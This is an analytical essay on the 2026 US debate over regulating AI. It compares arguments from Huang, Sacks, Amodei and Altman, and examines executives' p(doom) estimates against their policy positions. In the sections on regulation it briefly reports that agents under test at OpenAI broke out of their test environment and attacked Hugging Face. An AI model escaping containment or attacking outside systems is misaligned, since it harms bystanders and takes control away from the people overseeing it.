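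In July 2026 Sriram Krishnan, an outgoing White House adviser on AI, said the administration would not create an "FDA for AI", a central regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. He argued that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken America's lead over China, according to *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026). By early September Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had also urged the G20 group of large economies to adopt lighter regulation, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*.

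Trump went further on 29 September, promising never to "stifle the growth" of the technology and saying that AI leaders understood they "have to self-police" (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*). He also said that the country "automatically" has regulation through the Department of Justice and the FBI.

Founders and funders at a San Francisco event in October welcomed the hands-off approach, saying it would bring higher profits to companies building AI for defense and security, according to Tribune Chronicle's *AI founders cheer as Trump calls for industry to self-police* (2026). Higher profits give investors a reason to support the policy, but the argument that the public should support it needs other grounds.

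The administration has not always followed its stated preference. In June, for example, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, which led the company to shut off all public access to them. In October, Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that a new White House task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Trump's remarks therefore reflect his own preference more than a settled federal policy.

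Huang, Sacks and the others support their position with six separate claims. Someone could accept the one about China, for example, and reject the one about lawsuits.

### Rules written before the risks are known

In July 2026 Huang urged policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that had not happened, some of which he called "science fiction", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*. A month earlier he said that national security should always come first, but that officials must be "very specific about the risk" before they write export controls.

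A legislator who guesses wrong about which dangers AI will pose burdens companies and leaves the public exposed to the real ones. If Congress had passed a law in 2023 requiring companies to check their chatbots' answers for advice on weapons, it would have done nothing about the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in 2026. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei opposed detailed rules for much the same reason.

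Huang expects society to adapt to AI as it did to cars, by building sidewalks and crosswalks and stopping children from playing in the street. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, draws the opposite lesson from cars, since most people support licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles. Many traffic rules came after deaths had shown they were needed. Learning this way is tolerable if the early accidents are small and the law can catch up before the large ones, and Huang's argument depends on both being true of AI.

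David Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in the autumn, disputes the claim that the law can catch up later. He said in October that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks" and that he expected very serious safety challenges in the near term. If Congress needs two years to respond to an accident and a new model arrives every two months, about twelve new models will arrive before Congress responds.

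Supporters of law can also accept that nobody knows which risks will prove real and still want a transparency law, as Amodei did, because companies can be required to report incidents without anyone predicting what they will be. Huang's argument from uncertainty is therefore a good argument against detailed technical rules but a weak one against reporting requirements.

### Growth as the source of money for safety

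Huang said on a podcast in January 2026 that gloomy talk about AI was doing "a lot of damage". He argued that when 90% of the messaging is about existential risk, it discourages the investment that would make AI safer and more useful, according to DigiconAsia's *AI leader dismisses dire warnings about irresponsible AI as industry sabotage* (2026). Safety features cost money to develop, so a company that cannot raise capital will build fewer of them.

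In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, written for Heritage in July, Swanson (2026) credits decades of light-touch policy with the $3 trillion that the United States invested in the internet between 1995 and 2025. He expects American firms to invest more than $6 trillion in AI infrastructure over five years. That is more than $1.2 trillion a year, compared with an average of $100 billion a year for the internet, so a rule that deterred a tenth of the AI investment would block more money each year than the internet received in an average year. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned in August that excessive restrictions could drive capital out of the country, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026).

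Swanson also argues that good AI can counter bad AI. He writes that advanced models have found and patched thousands of previously unknown software flaws. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face repelled them using GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. A rule that kept strong models away from ordinary companies might have left Hugging Face with weaker defenses, although the attack would not have happened without OpenAI's model.

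Growth improves safety only if companies spend enough of the proceeds on it. Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, which means checking that a design works, and 20% into design. He said most AI developers put 80% into capability. He expects that ratio to reverse and thinks the computing power they use for evaluation could grow tenfold.

Suppose a developer spends $8 billion on capability and $2 billion on verification. If its budget doubles and the split stays the same, verification gains $2 billion and capability gains $8 billion. If the split flips and the budget stays the same, verification gains $6 billion. Huang's argument therefore depends more on his prediction that the balance will flip than on growth. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to check its chips before release, since it cannot repair a flawed chip with a software update. AI developers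 can change a model after release, so they have less reason to check first.

Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, answered Huang at the April event. He said that other industries operate successfully under regulation and that well-crafted rules could make American AI "the safest, the best". In Khanna's view, a legal standard could bring about the shift toward verification that Huang expects to happen anyway.

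There is a little evidence on whether laws slow the industry's growth. Kahn reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025. California's transparency law was in force throughout that period. But California cannot block a model, so we can't infer from Anthropic's growth how investors would react to a regulator that could.

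### Regulating products instead of models

A practical advantage of Huang's proposal to regulate products is that the regulators already know their fields. An agency that approves medical devices can test software that reads X-rays, and a transport agency can test a self-driving car, without either having to work out everything a general-purpose model might do. A regulator of models would have to judge thousands of possible uses, including some that no customer has thought of yet.

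The scheme works if every serious danger arises in a product that some agency oversees. Many would; a dangerous medical tool, for example, falls under medical rules whether or not it contains AI. But if a subscriber asks an ordinary chatbot for help making a pathogen, no health or transport regulator is responsible for the chatbot. The criminal law that Trump mentioned would apply to the subscriber, probably after the fact.

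Harm can also occur before there is a product. Huang blamed AI's current security problems on "products that had not been ready for release", but this does not fit the Hugging Face case well, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke in. Withholding them from release would not have prevented the break-in. His advice to test in sealed laboratories does address the problem, but it concerns how models are developed, so no regulator would enforce it under a law limited to products. His condition for adding new laws, a deployment that goes wrong, would not clearly cover the break-in either, because nobody had deployed the agents.

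In a broader reply, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the federal government builds up "regulatory debt" when it governs a new technology through laws written for other industries. They base the idea on "technical debt", a phrase the programmer Ward Cunningham coined in 1992 to explain why his team kept rewriting its code. Programmers on a deadline take shortcuts, and each new feature built on those shortcuts takes more work than the last, until the team has to stop and rebuild.

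They argue that AI makes this debt worse because it depends on markets that Washington never properly regulated, such as data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores. They want Congress to rework the existing rules and create a new expert agency. Their argument is effective against the claim that existing law is enough, but weaker against regulating products, because Congress could address the debt with new product laws and still not regulate models.

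### Customers, lawsuits and the choice not to ship

Amodei and Altman say that competition makes it hard for a company to slow down, but Huang does not accept this as an excuse. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) quotes him telling Klein, "These are companies with agency." He argues that any of them can decide not to launch an unsafe product, and that those that launch one anyway face civil and possibly criminal liability. "We have lots of laws and regulations," he said. "Apply it."

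Sacks made a similar argument on X in September. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, since they are at the frontier, but to stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks objected to an approval process that would supersede product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods. Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. In an interview with CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he suggested that the fears were overblown: "I think this is becoming a panic."

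Swanson argues that robust competition is often the best regulation, because businesses and consumers will choose providers that respect their privacy and security. Customers are good judges of some failures. For example, a bank will drop a model that leaks its clients' data. But a rogue agent can also harm bystanders, as it did Hugging Face, and they may never have bought anything from the developer.

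Sacks's worry about approval is reasonable. If a regulator certified a model and the model then did damage, the developer could tell a court that it had done all the law required. Since November, Amodei has held that obeying a federal AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, so he and Sacks want the same result here. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means that a victim need not prove the maker was careless. The AI Act will continue to apply, so Europe will have both regulation and strict liability.

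Klein challenged Huang with the employees' letter, which says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang replied that nobody was pushing developers to ship untested products, and that he had never before heard chief executives ask for relief from antitrust or liability law so that they could pace themselves. The voluntary pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support him, since they show that a company can wait, but the signatories were describing what a company is likely to do when its rivals don't wait.

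Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agrees with Huang that companies should not build what they cannot control. But he concluded that people should not automatically see regulation as bad, according to *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing* (Gao, 2026). Robinson was firmer, saying of developers policing themselves, "This is no substitute for hard law."

### The race with China

Sacks has made this claim more often than any other. In January 2026, while still AI czar, he said that the United States could "lose the AI race" through too much pessimism (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). In June he put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In August he wrote that "a DMV for AI", a reference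 to the state offices that issue driver's licenses, would "create long queues" of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States, because China would not adopt the same constraints.

How much an approval queue would reduce America's lead over China depends on what developers can do while they wait. If approval takes two months and a company works on its next model in the meantime, every American model reaches customers two months late. A seven-month lead would then shrink to five months and stay there.

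If the wait instead stops work on the next model, Amodei's 60-day minimum would stretch a 120-day cycle to 180 days. The company would then advance at two-thirds of its former speed and lose a month of its lead every three months. A rival that kept its pace would close a gap of six to nine months in 18 to 27 months. This is a worst case, but it shows that Sacks's concern applies more strongly to limits on development than to tests before release.

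Both calculations assume that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Kratsios himself has accused Moonshot, a Chinese developer, of distilling Anthropic's technology, which means training its own model on the output of Anthropic's. If Chinese companies learn partly from American models, slower American releases would slow them down too, and the American lead would shrink less.

Swanson makes a bolder version of the argument. He wrote in July that two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, nearly matched the best American ones at lower cost and that China had "nearly caught up". If so, holding back an American model for fear of hackers achieves little, since hackers can soon download a Chinese one. But if the American lead is almost gone, testing American models puts little of it at risk, which weakens his side's case. Swanson and Sacks gave quite different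 estimates of the lead within two months of each other.

Kahn points out that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labeling data and identifying AI-generated content, and that America won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on nuclear material. The Chinese laws show that Beijing is willing to regulate AI, but labeling a video does not delay the training of a frontier model, so they are only a partial answer to Sacks. Kahn also says Congress could exempt models built for national security, though he thinks this would probably be a bad idea.

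Observers have also read China's intentions differently. Swanson wrote that President Xi Jinping had just ordered "full-speed ahead". Two months later, in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted even Xi's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

The advocates of growth also disagree about what else to do about China. Nvidia opposed the Biden administration's limits on chip sales to China, and Huang warned that China would respond by making its own advanced chips. Nvidia has since won approval to resume some of those sales. Amodei wants the opposite combination: tighter limits on chips and more rules for American developers.

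### Who gains from regulation

"No company should ask the government for more regulation," Huang said in January. He called such requests "deeply conflicted" because the executives who make them are acting in their own interest. In July he told Axios that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage", without naming any. The libertarian magazine Reason put the accusation in a headline in June, in *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026).

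Sacks has given the most specific account of how this would work. On 17 October he wrote that a safety bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would classify models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November. The cutoff is a tenth of California's threshold and, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), about a hundredth of the computing used for leading models.

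His objection is about fixed costs, which do not shrink with the size of the company. If audits, security and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.05% of it, while a startup with $20 million would pay 25%.

If computing keeps getting cheaper, a threshold that never moves would eventually cover companies that nobody considers to be at the frontier. California's legislative analysts associated 10^26 operations with a cost of more than $100 million, so at the same rate 10^25 operations would cost about $10 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same training run would cost $2.5 million four years later, and many more companies could afford it.

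Amodei had already replied to the general charge in August, in a post that Kahn describes. He said Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. Most of the duties in California's law, for example, begin at $500 million in revenue. A similar revenue test in the federal bill would remove most of Sacks's objection about startups, whatever the computing threshold.

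Sacks said in October that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". If he meant it, he and Amodei disagree partly about which companies the bill should cover. But in August he had opposed even a private standards body of the kind Hassabis proposed, calling it a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI" because a voluntary scheme could become mandatory. He was right that it could, though Hassabis had said openly that the reviews might later become a condition of market access.

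In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller company that builds language models for businesses and governments, objected to Amodei's request that the government grant a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. Gomez told *The Times* that the plan was "a cartel by any other name" and that these companies wanted to "dictate the terms for everyone else". Sacks also used the word "cartel". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI now face an antitrust lawsuit over an agreement to slow development, which the plaintiffs call self-serving.

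Gomez's complaint often doesn't support the side that quotes it, because he was attacking rules that large companies would write together, which is a form of self-governance. If Congress wrote the rules, Cohere would at least have a chance to be heard before they took effect. Trump's idea of companies "policing each other" is harder to reconcile with Gomez's objection, because the rivals would first have to agree on standards.

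The talk of cartels reflects a more serious worry about power. According to Kahn, Sacks wrote in August that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks's own side thinks it is too powerful to concentrate in a few hands. Swanson fears a partnership between the government and one or two dominant AI companies, with safety as the excuse. He compares it to social media companies working with government to "censor and propagandize". Amodei shares some of this concern. He wrote in August that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing, and that open models only partly solve the problem because people need computing to run those too. He wanted rules that would leave room for open models.

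Huang has his own interests in the debate, since Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer and would probably sell fewer if the industry slowed. DigiconAsia notes that critics have also described his campaign against export controls as self-serving. His interests do not make him wrong, any more than Anthropic's make Amodei wrong, but his rule that no company should ask for more regulation would be more persuasive if it also applied to companies that ask for less.

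Huang resigned as chief executive in November and returned on 23 November, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still set to testify before Congress next week* (2026). After his testimony, the lawyer and commentator Ray Brescia argued that the episode had exposed the case against regulation as a "smoke screen". He writes in *Huang Testimony Screams "Regulate AI"* (2026) that Nvidia's chips have been flowing unchecked through the black market. If so, that is evidence against relying on existing laws without better enforcement, but it is little evidence of how developers handle their models.

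## Executives' views on existential risk compared with their views on regulation

Amodei thinks AI could go very badly and wants a law that binds every frontier developer, while Huang thinks the warnings of doom are baseless and wants no new law on AI models. Judging by these two, executives' views of the danger determine what they want from government. One could check this by comparing more executives at the same date, or by following a few who changed position to see whether their view of the risk or their view of the law changed first.

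Either way, the executives' estimates need some care, because they are not all estimates of the same thing.

### What the numbers refer to

People in the field call such an estimate p(doom), short for "probability of doom". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who give a number mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

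When an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). That would presumably include a permanent dictatorship that used AI to keep power, which humanity would survive. In February 2025, Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" at 20% (Pillay, *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, 2025). We therefore can't tell from these figures whether Amodei thinks extinction is more likely than Musk does.

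The estimates also cover different periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the odds at 10% to 20% within three decades (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and Musk gave no period for their figures, and Huang's 0% covers only the years to 2030.

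If the danger were the same every year, a probability *P* over *T* years would correspond to this chance in any one year:

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

Hubinger's 10% over ten years works out to a risk of about 1.05% a year, and Hinton's 20% over thirty years to about 0.74%. So Hubinger is more worried than Hinton, even though his number is smaller. At his yearly rate, the risk over thirty years would be 27%. Amodei's 25% could mean 2.8% a year if he meant the next decade, or 0.4% a year if he meant the rest of the century.

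The danger is unlikely to be the same every year, though. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2032, and expects the danger to start then, could consistently put the risk at 0% by 2030 and 25% by 2040. Huang's zero and Amodei's 25% could therefore both be right, although the two men disagree about much more than the date.

An estimate of p(doom) also depends on what the speaker expects governments to do. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on a podcast in June 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He argued that humanity is more likely to rally against the risk as it gets higher, according to Axios. Suppose two executives agree that the risk is 30% without a law and 10% with one. If the first thinks a law is 90% likely, she will report 12%. If the second thinks it is 10% likely, he will report 28%. Their estimates would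 differ widely even though they agree about the danger and how much a law would reduce it.

Some insiders refuse to put a figure on existential risk. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune in August 2026 that the probability was "not zero" and that anything beyond that was a guess.

### The one-sentence statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists other signatories by company:

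- **Anthropic:** Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah
- **OpenAI:** Adam D'Angelo, a board member, and Wojciech Zaremba
- **Google DeepMind:** Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim
- **xAI:** Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, both co-founders

Musk is not on the institute's list, though he had been warning about extinction for longer than most of the people on it. A signature is therefore a poor measure of how worried someone is. It is also a poor measure of which policies they favor, since the sentence they signed does not mention law. A signatory could want anything from a research budget to a ban.

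### Ten executives compared

The table gives each person's latest clear statements and the role they held at the time. A dash marks an empty cell, though the person may have spoken on the subject.

| Executive and role | What the company sells | View of existential risk | View of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Claude models | 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" (September 2025) | A law binding every frontier developer, with power to block training and release (November 2026) |
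| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | ChatGPT and the models behind it | Even aligned superintelligence might be beyond human control (November 2026); odds of extinction "very low", no number (July 2026) | Welcomes federal safety requirements (September 2026); asks developers to agree on limits (November 2026) |
| Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind | Gemini models; the parent company sells advertising and cloud computing | AI "could also be terribly destructive", no number (2025) | An industry-funded body under federal oversight, voluntary at first (July 2026); a global pact on human control (November 2026) |
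| Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX, which owns xAI | Grok models, rocket launches, satellite internet | A greater risk than nuclear weapons (September 2026); 20% chance of "annihilation" (February 2025) | More government oversight (September 2026) |
| Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI | Software, cloud computing, AI models | — | "No path forward without regulation" (around 1 December 2026) |
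| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | Advertising on social networks; AI models | Deception by AI is among "longer-term theoretical risks" (2024) | The White House Accord is "a start" (September 2026) |
| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google | Advertising, cloud computing, Gemini models | Optimistic, but underlying risk "pretty high" (June 2025) | — |
| Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft | Software, cloud computing, AI models | "Not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving (2023) | Welcomed the Hassabis plan (July 2026) |
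| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | AI chips | 0% chance that the world ends by 2030 (September 2026) | No new laws on models; apply existing ones first (September 2026) |
| Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD | AI chips and other processors | — | — |

The statements from Zuckerberg, Pichai and Nadella on risk predate the incidents of 2026, so their views may have changed. Nadella's is the oldest. According to Pillay, he added in February 2025 that "legal infrastructure" would be the biggest limit on powerful systems, because a dangerous one would face court action before it became a real problem. This is a reason to worry less about the danger, but only if there are laws for the courts to apply.

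### Sorting the ten

An executive counts as concerned about existential risk if they have described AI as a serious danger to humanity's survival or to human control, and as unconcerned if they have played that danger down. An executive counts as a supporter of regulation if their own proposal or demand would give government more authority over frontier developers than it has now. This includes a scheme that starts with voluntary reviews if government would oversee it, but not praise for somebody else's plan.

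| | Wants more government authority | Wants no new law on models | Unclear or no statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Musk | None | Pichai |
| Unconcerned | None | Huang | Zuckerberg, Nadella |
| Unclear or no statement | Suleyman | None | Su |

Only five of the ten executives have a clear position on both questions. Four are concerned about existential risk and support new laws, and one is unconcerned and opposes them. All five fit the simple pattern, but a four-to-one split is weak evidence for it. Even if the two opinions were unrelated, there would be a one-in-five chance that the unconcerned executive was also the one opponent of new laws.

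Some of the placements are debatable too. Pichai could go in either row. Zuckerberg counts as unconcerned only about AI escaping control, since he said on a podcast in 2024 that he lay awake worrying about an untrustworthy government or company having very strong AI. Suleyman has said that companies should not build what they cannot control, but that does not show how likely he thinks a loss of control is. If the sorting had used Altman's words from the end of July 2026, he would have been an unconcerned supporter of regulation, which would have broken the pattern.

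These five are also not independent of one another. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" when Amodei published his September essay. All ten also run companies that build AI or supply those that do. Someone who thought AI was almost certain to kill everyone would be unlikely to take such a job, so the group leaves out the most pessimistic people in the field.

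About a dozen public statements, even from interested parties, are enough to refute a sweeping claim, such as that the industry as a whole opposes regulation. Critics can also hold the speakers to what they said. But readers cannot tell from these statements what an executive privately believes, or what the thousands of people who do the technical work think.

### Altman's changes of position

Altman has changed his public position more often than anyone else in the table, on both subjects.

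| Date | On risk | On regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's survival | — |
| January 2023 | The bad case is "lights-out for all of us" | — |
| May 2023 | Signs the extinction statement | Asks senators for federal licensing and outside audits |
| May 2025 | — | Tells senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" |
| June 2025 | The transition will feel "impressive but manageable" | — |
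| July 2026 | Odds of extinction are "very low" | Proposes an international forum that could withhold access to models and markets |
| September 2026 | A 10% risk of catastrophe is not acceptable | Welcomes a federal framework but will not wait for it |
| October 2026 | The world must accept some "bad things", but not catastrophic risks | The White House Accord is "much better than nothing" |
| November 2026 | Even aligned superintelligence might be beyond human control | Proposes limits that developers would agree on |

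The sharpest contrast is between Sam Altman's two Senate appearances. In 2023 he asked for licensing, and in 2025 he warned against mandatory government approval, which is roughly the same thing. He need not have contradicted himself about the danger. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, he argued in 2025 that mandatory approval would harm American leadership in AI, and someone can believe that while still thinking AI might kill everyone.

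But his public tone on risk had changed a great deal. *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023) had the "lights-out" remark in its headline, while the June 2025 essay reassured readers that society is resilient and adapts quickly. The essay appeared about a month after the Senate hearing, so on the public record his position on policy changed before his view of risk did. A one-month gap is weak evidence of that order, since he could have held both opinions for much longer.

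It is harder to determine which opinion shifted back first. In November 2025, OpenAI described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and asked whether the whole field should slow down. Altman's plan for an international forum came eight months later, which suggests that concern about risk came first. But on 30 July 2026, after he had published that plan, a reporter on Capitol Hill asked him for the odds that AI wipes out humanity. He said "very low" and would not give a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). He sounded much more worried six weeks later, so his own statements, unlike OpenAI's, suggest that concern about risk came second.

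In that later interview, he said OpenAI could not "push much further on capabilities" without progress on alignment and on monitoring what models do. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) also reports his remark that a 10% risk was unacceptable. He was setting a limit on the risk he would tolerate rather than estimating the odds, so the remark is compatible with thinking them "very low". *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a similar distinction he drew in October between ordinary harms that people must put up with and catastrophic ones they must not.

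Altman's position in 2026 is only a partial return to his position in 2023. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that in September Altman welcomed "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements" and added that OpenAI did not need legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. A framework could include licensing, but he did not ask for it. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*, reports that in October he thought more than the accord would be needed and that policymakers had not yet felt how fast AI was advancing.

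Altman's statements also fit the changes in his audience at least as well as they fit any change in the evidence about risk. In 2023, senators were looking for a way to regulate AI. By spring 2025, the new administration seemed to have no interest in doing so. In September 2026, the public was alarmed, and a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives", had drawn more than 110 million views.

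### Musk's reasons for building what he fears

Musk has been the most consistent of the group. In 2014 he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and asked for regulatory oversight. He told senators in 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero, and in 2024 he put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10% to 20%. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) counted him with Altman and Amodei among the leaders who wanted external governance in September 2026. His support for regulation fits his view of the risk, but his ownership of a frontier developer looks odd.

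Part of the explanation may be that he regards very capable AI as inevitable, in which case staying out of the business would protect nobody. In July 2025, after releasing Grok 4, he said such AI would most likely be good. He had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it. A few months later he said that in the long term AI would be in charge, "not humans".

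Amodei made a more careful version of this argument in 2025, when he said that building too fast risks humanity losing control, while building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win. On this view, a developer should compare what happens if it builds with what happens if only its rivals do. Suppose Musk thinks the risk is 20% if others build alone and 19% if xAI joins them, because he trusts his own judgment more than theirs. Building would then seem to reduce the risk. But if five developers all reason this way and their competition speeds up development, the total risk can rise even though each believes it is helping.

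A developer might build AI and ask for regulation at the same time because a law would bind its rivals too. A developer's high risk estimate is therefore not proof of bad faith, but this reasoning is very convenient for anyone who wanted to build AI anyway.

### How far Huang moved between August and September

In March 2026 Huang was fairly mild about executives who warned of AI's dangers. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) quotes him calling the desire to warn people "really terrific" and saying, "Warning is good, scaring is less good". The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex' for AI stigma* reports that by the end of April he was complaining about chief executives with a "God complex", though mostly over predictions of job losses.

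Later in the year, Trump phoned Huang while he was on stage at the All-In Summit and called the fear of AI a hoax. Huang, without using that word, said that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science and that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts this with his comments to CBS News in mid-September, when he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero and said the industry should go as fast as it can, regardless of anyone else. Dina calls the second advice the opposite of the first.

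The change looks smaller once Huang's other remarks from September are included. Dina worked from an excerpt that CBS released before the full broadcast. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang also said in the full interview that companies should go as fast as they can, "but not faster than we should", and that concerns about safety were legitimate. He made similar remarks at Dreamforce and to Ezra Klein that month, and he never withdrew the advice to pace. The clearest change was in how he spoke about the people giving the warnings. In March he had described their motives as good, but in September he called them "irresponsible" and said they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons".

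Huang was responding to that month's public argument about whether AI could kill everyone by 2030, and a very low number is easy to defend for so short a period. His answer of zero is still remarkable because it affects the policy argument in a way that no other low number does. In a world of 8 billion people, a law that reduced the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives on average, and most people would accept considerable burdens for that. If the risk is exactly zero, no law can reduce it, so no burden is justified. Huang could have said "very low", as Altman did, but then he would have had to explain why the remaining risk did not justify a law.

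### Whether risk or policy moved first

Huang's view of regulation barely changed while his statements about risk became more absolute. He publicly warned against "premature regulation" in April, five months before he put the risk at 0%. This order does not show that he chose the number to suit his policy view, because he may have thought the risk was zero all along and seen no need to say so until Coxon's post made it a national subject.

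Amodei, by contrast, described his fears before he called for binding regulation. He published a long essay in January 2026. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it repeated his known fears, sometimes in starker language and with shorter timelines. He called for binding regulation in June, and in September he wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that AI companies also needed to slow down.

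Yet Amodei's p(doom) does not explain the change. He had already put it at 25% before September 2025, when he still wanted only transparency rules. In 2026 he came to expect trouble sooner and could describe it more clearly. So p(doom) is a poor predictor of the policies an executive supports, even for the one who fits the pattern best. Legislators would learn more by asking which dangers an executive expects within two years.

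Amodei formed his view on risk before his view on regulation, while Huang formed his after. For Altman, the order depends on which statements one picks. Musk has held both views since 2014, so his case doesn't show which came first.

### Commercial position as a rival explanation

Perhaps neither opinion causes the other, and both follow from what the company sells. If so, one would expect the head of a chipmaker to think AI is safe and regulation is harmful. A leading developer, by contrast, might gain from regulatory capture, and a reputation for caution may attract customers.

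The evidence for this is strongest in Anthropic's case. Kahn writes that the company's focus on safety has helped it win large business customers, because many steps that make a model less dangerous also make it more reliable. He calls Amodei's January essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy, though he does not think Amodei is insincere. When Hubinger said in September that AI could kill all humans, some people called it "fear marketing" because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

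Anthropic had to deny that Amodei thought only his company could build safe AI. It told Fortune (2025) that he had asked for a transparency standard that would apply to every developer, including Anthropic.

Several facts do not fit a purely commercial explanation of these warnings. Musk was calling AI an existential threat in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. Hinton's estimate is close to Musk's, and he has no AI company to promote. In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI's initial public offering would be "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not happen before 2027 (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). Such a delay has a cost, although a company might also have ordinary financial reasons to wait.

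Executives with the same commercial interests also speak differently about extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed these risks in interviews, while leaders of its owner, Google, did not. At the Paris AI summit that February, Pichai said the biggest risk could be "missing out". Meta is a frontier developer like OpenAI and Anthropic, but Zuckerberg has shown much less concern about extinction than Altman or Amodei. A defender of the commercial explanation could reply that their interests do differ, because Pichai has to reassure shareholders and Meta earns its money from advertising.

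If warnings and reassurance are both marketing, requests for rules are attempts to shut out rivals, and opposition to rules is an attempt to avoid costs, then nothing an executive says could count against the theory that these statements are self-interested. To be testable, the theory has to predict something specific, for example that an executive's support for a rule will fall when the rule starts to cost their company more than its competitors. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by Pillay, points to behavior of this kind when she says that AI teams have several times had to cut corners to beat a competitor to a launch date, whatever their leaders were saying in public.

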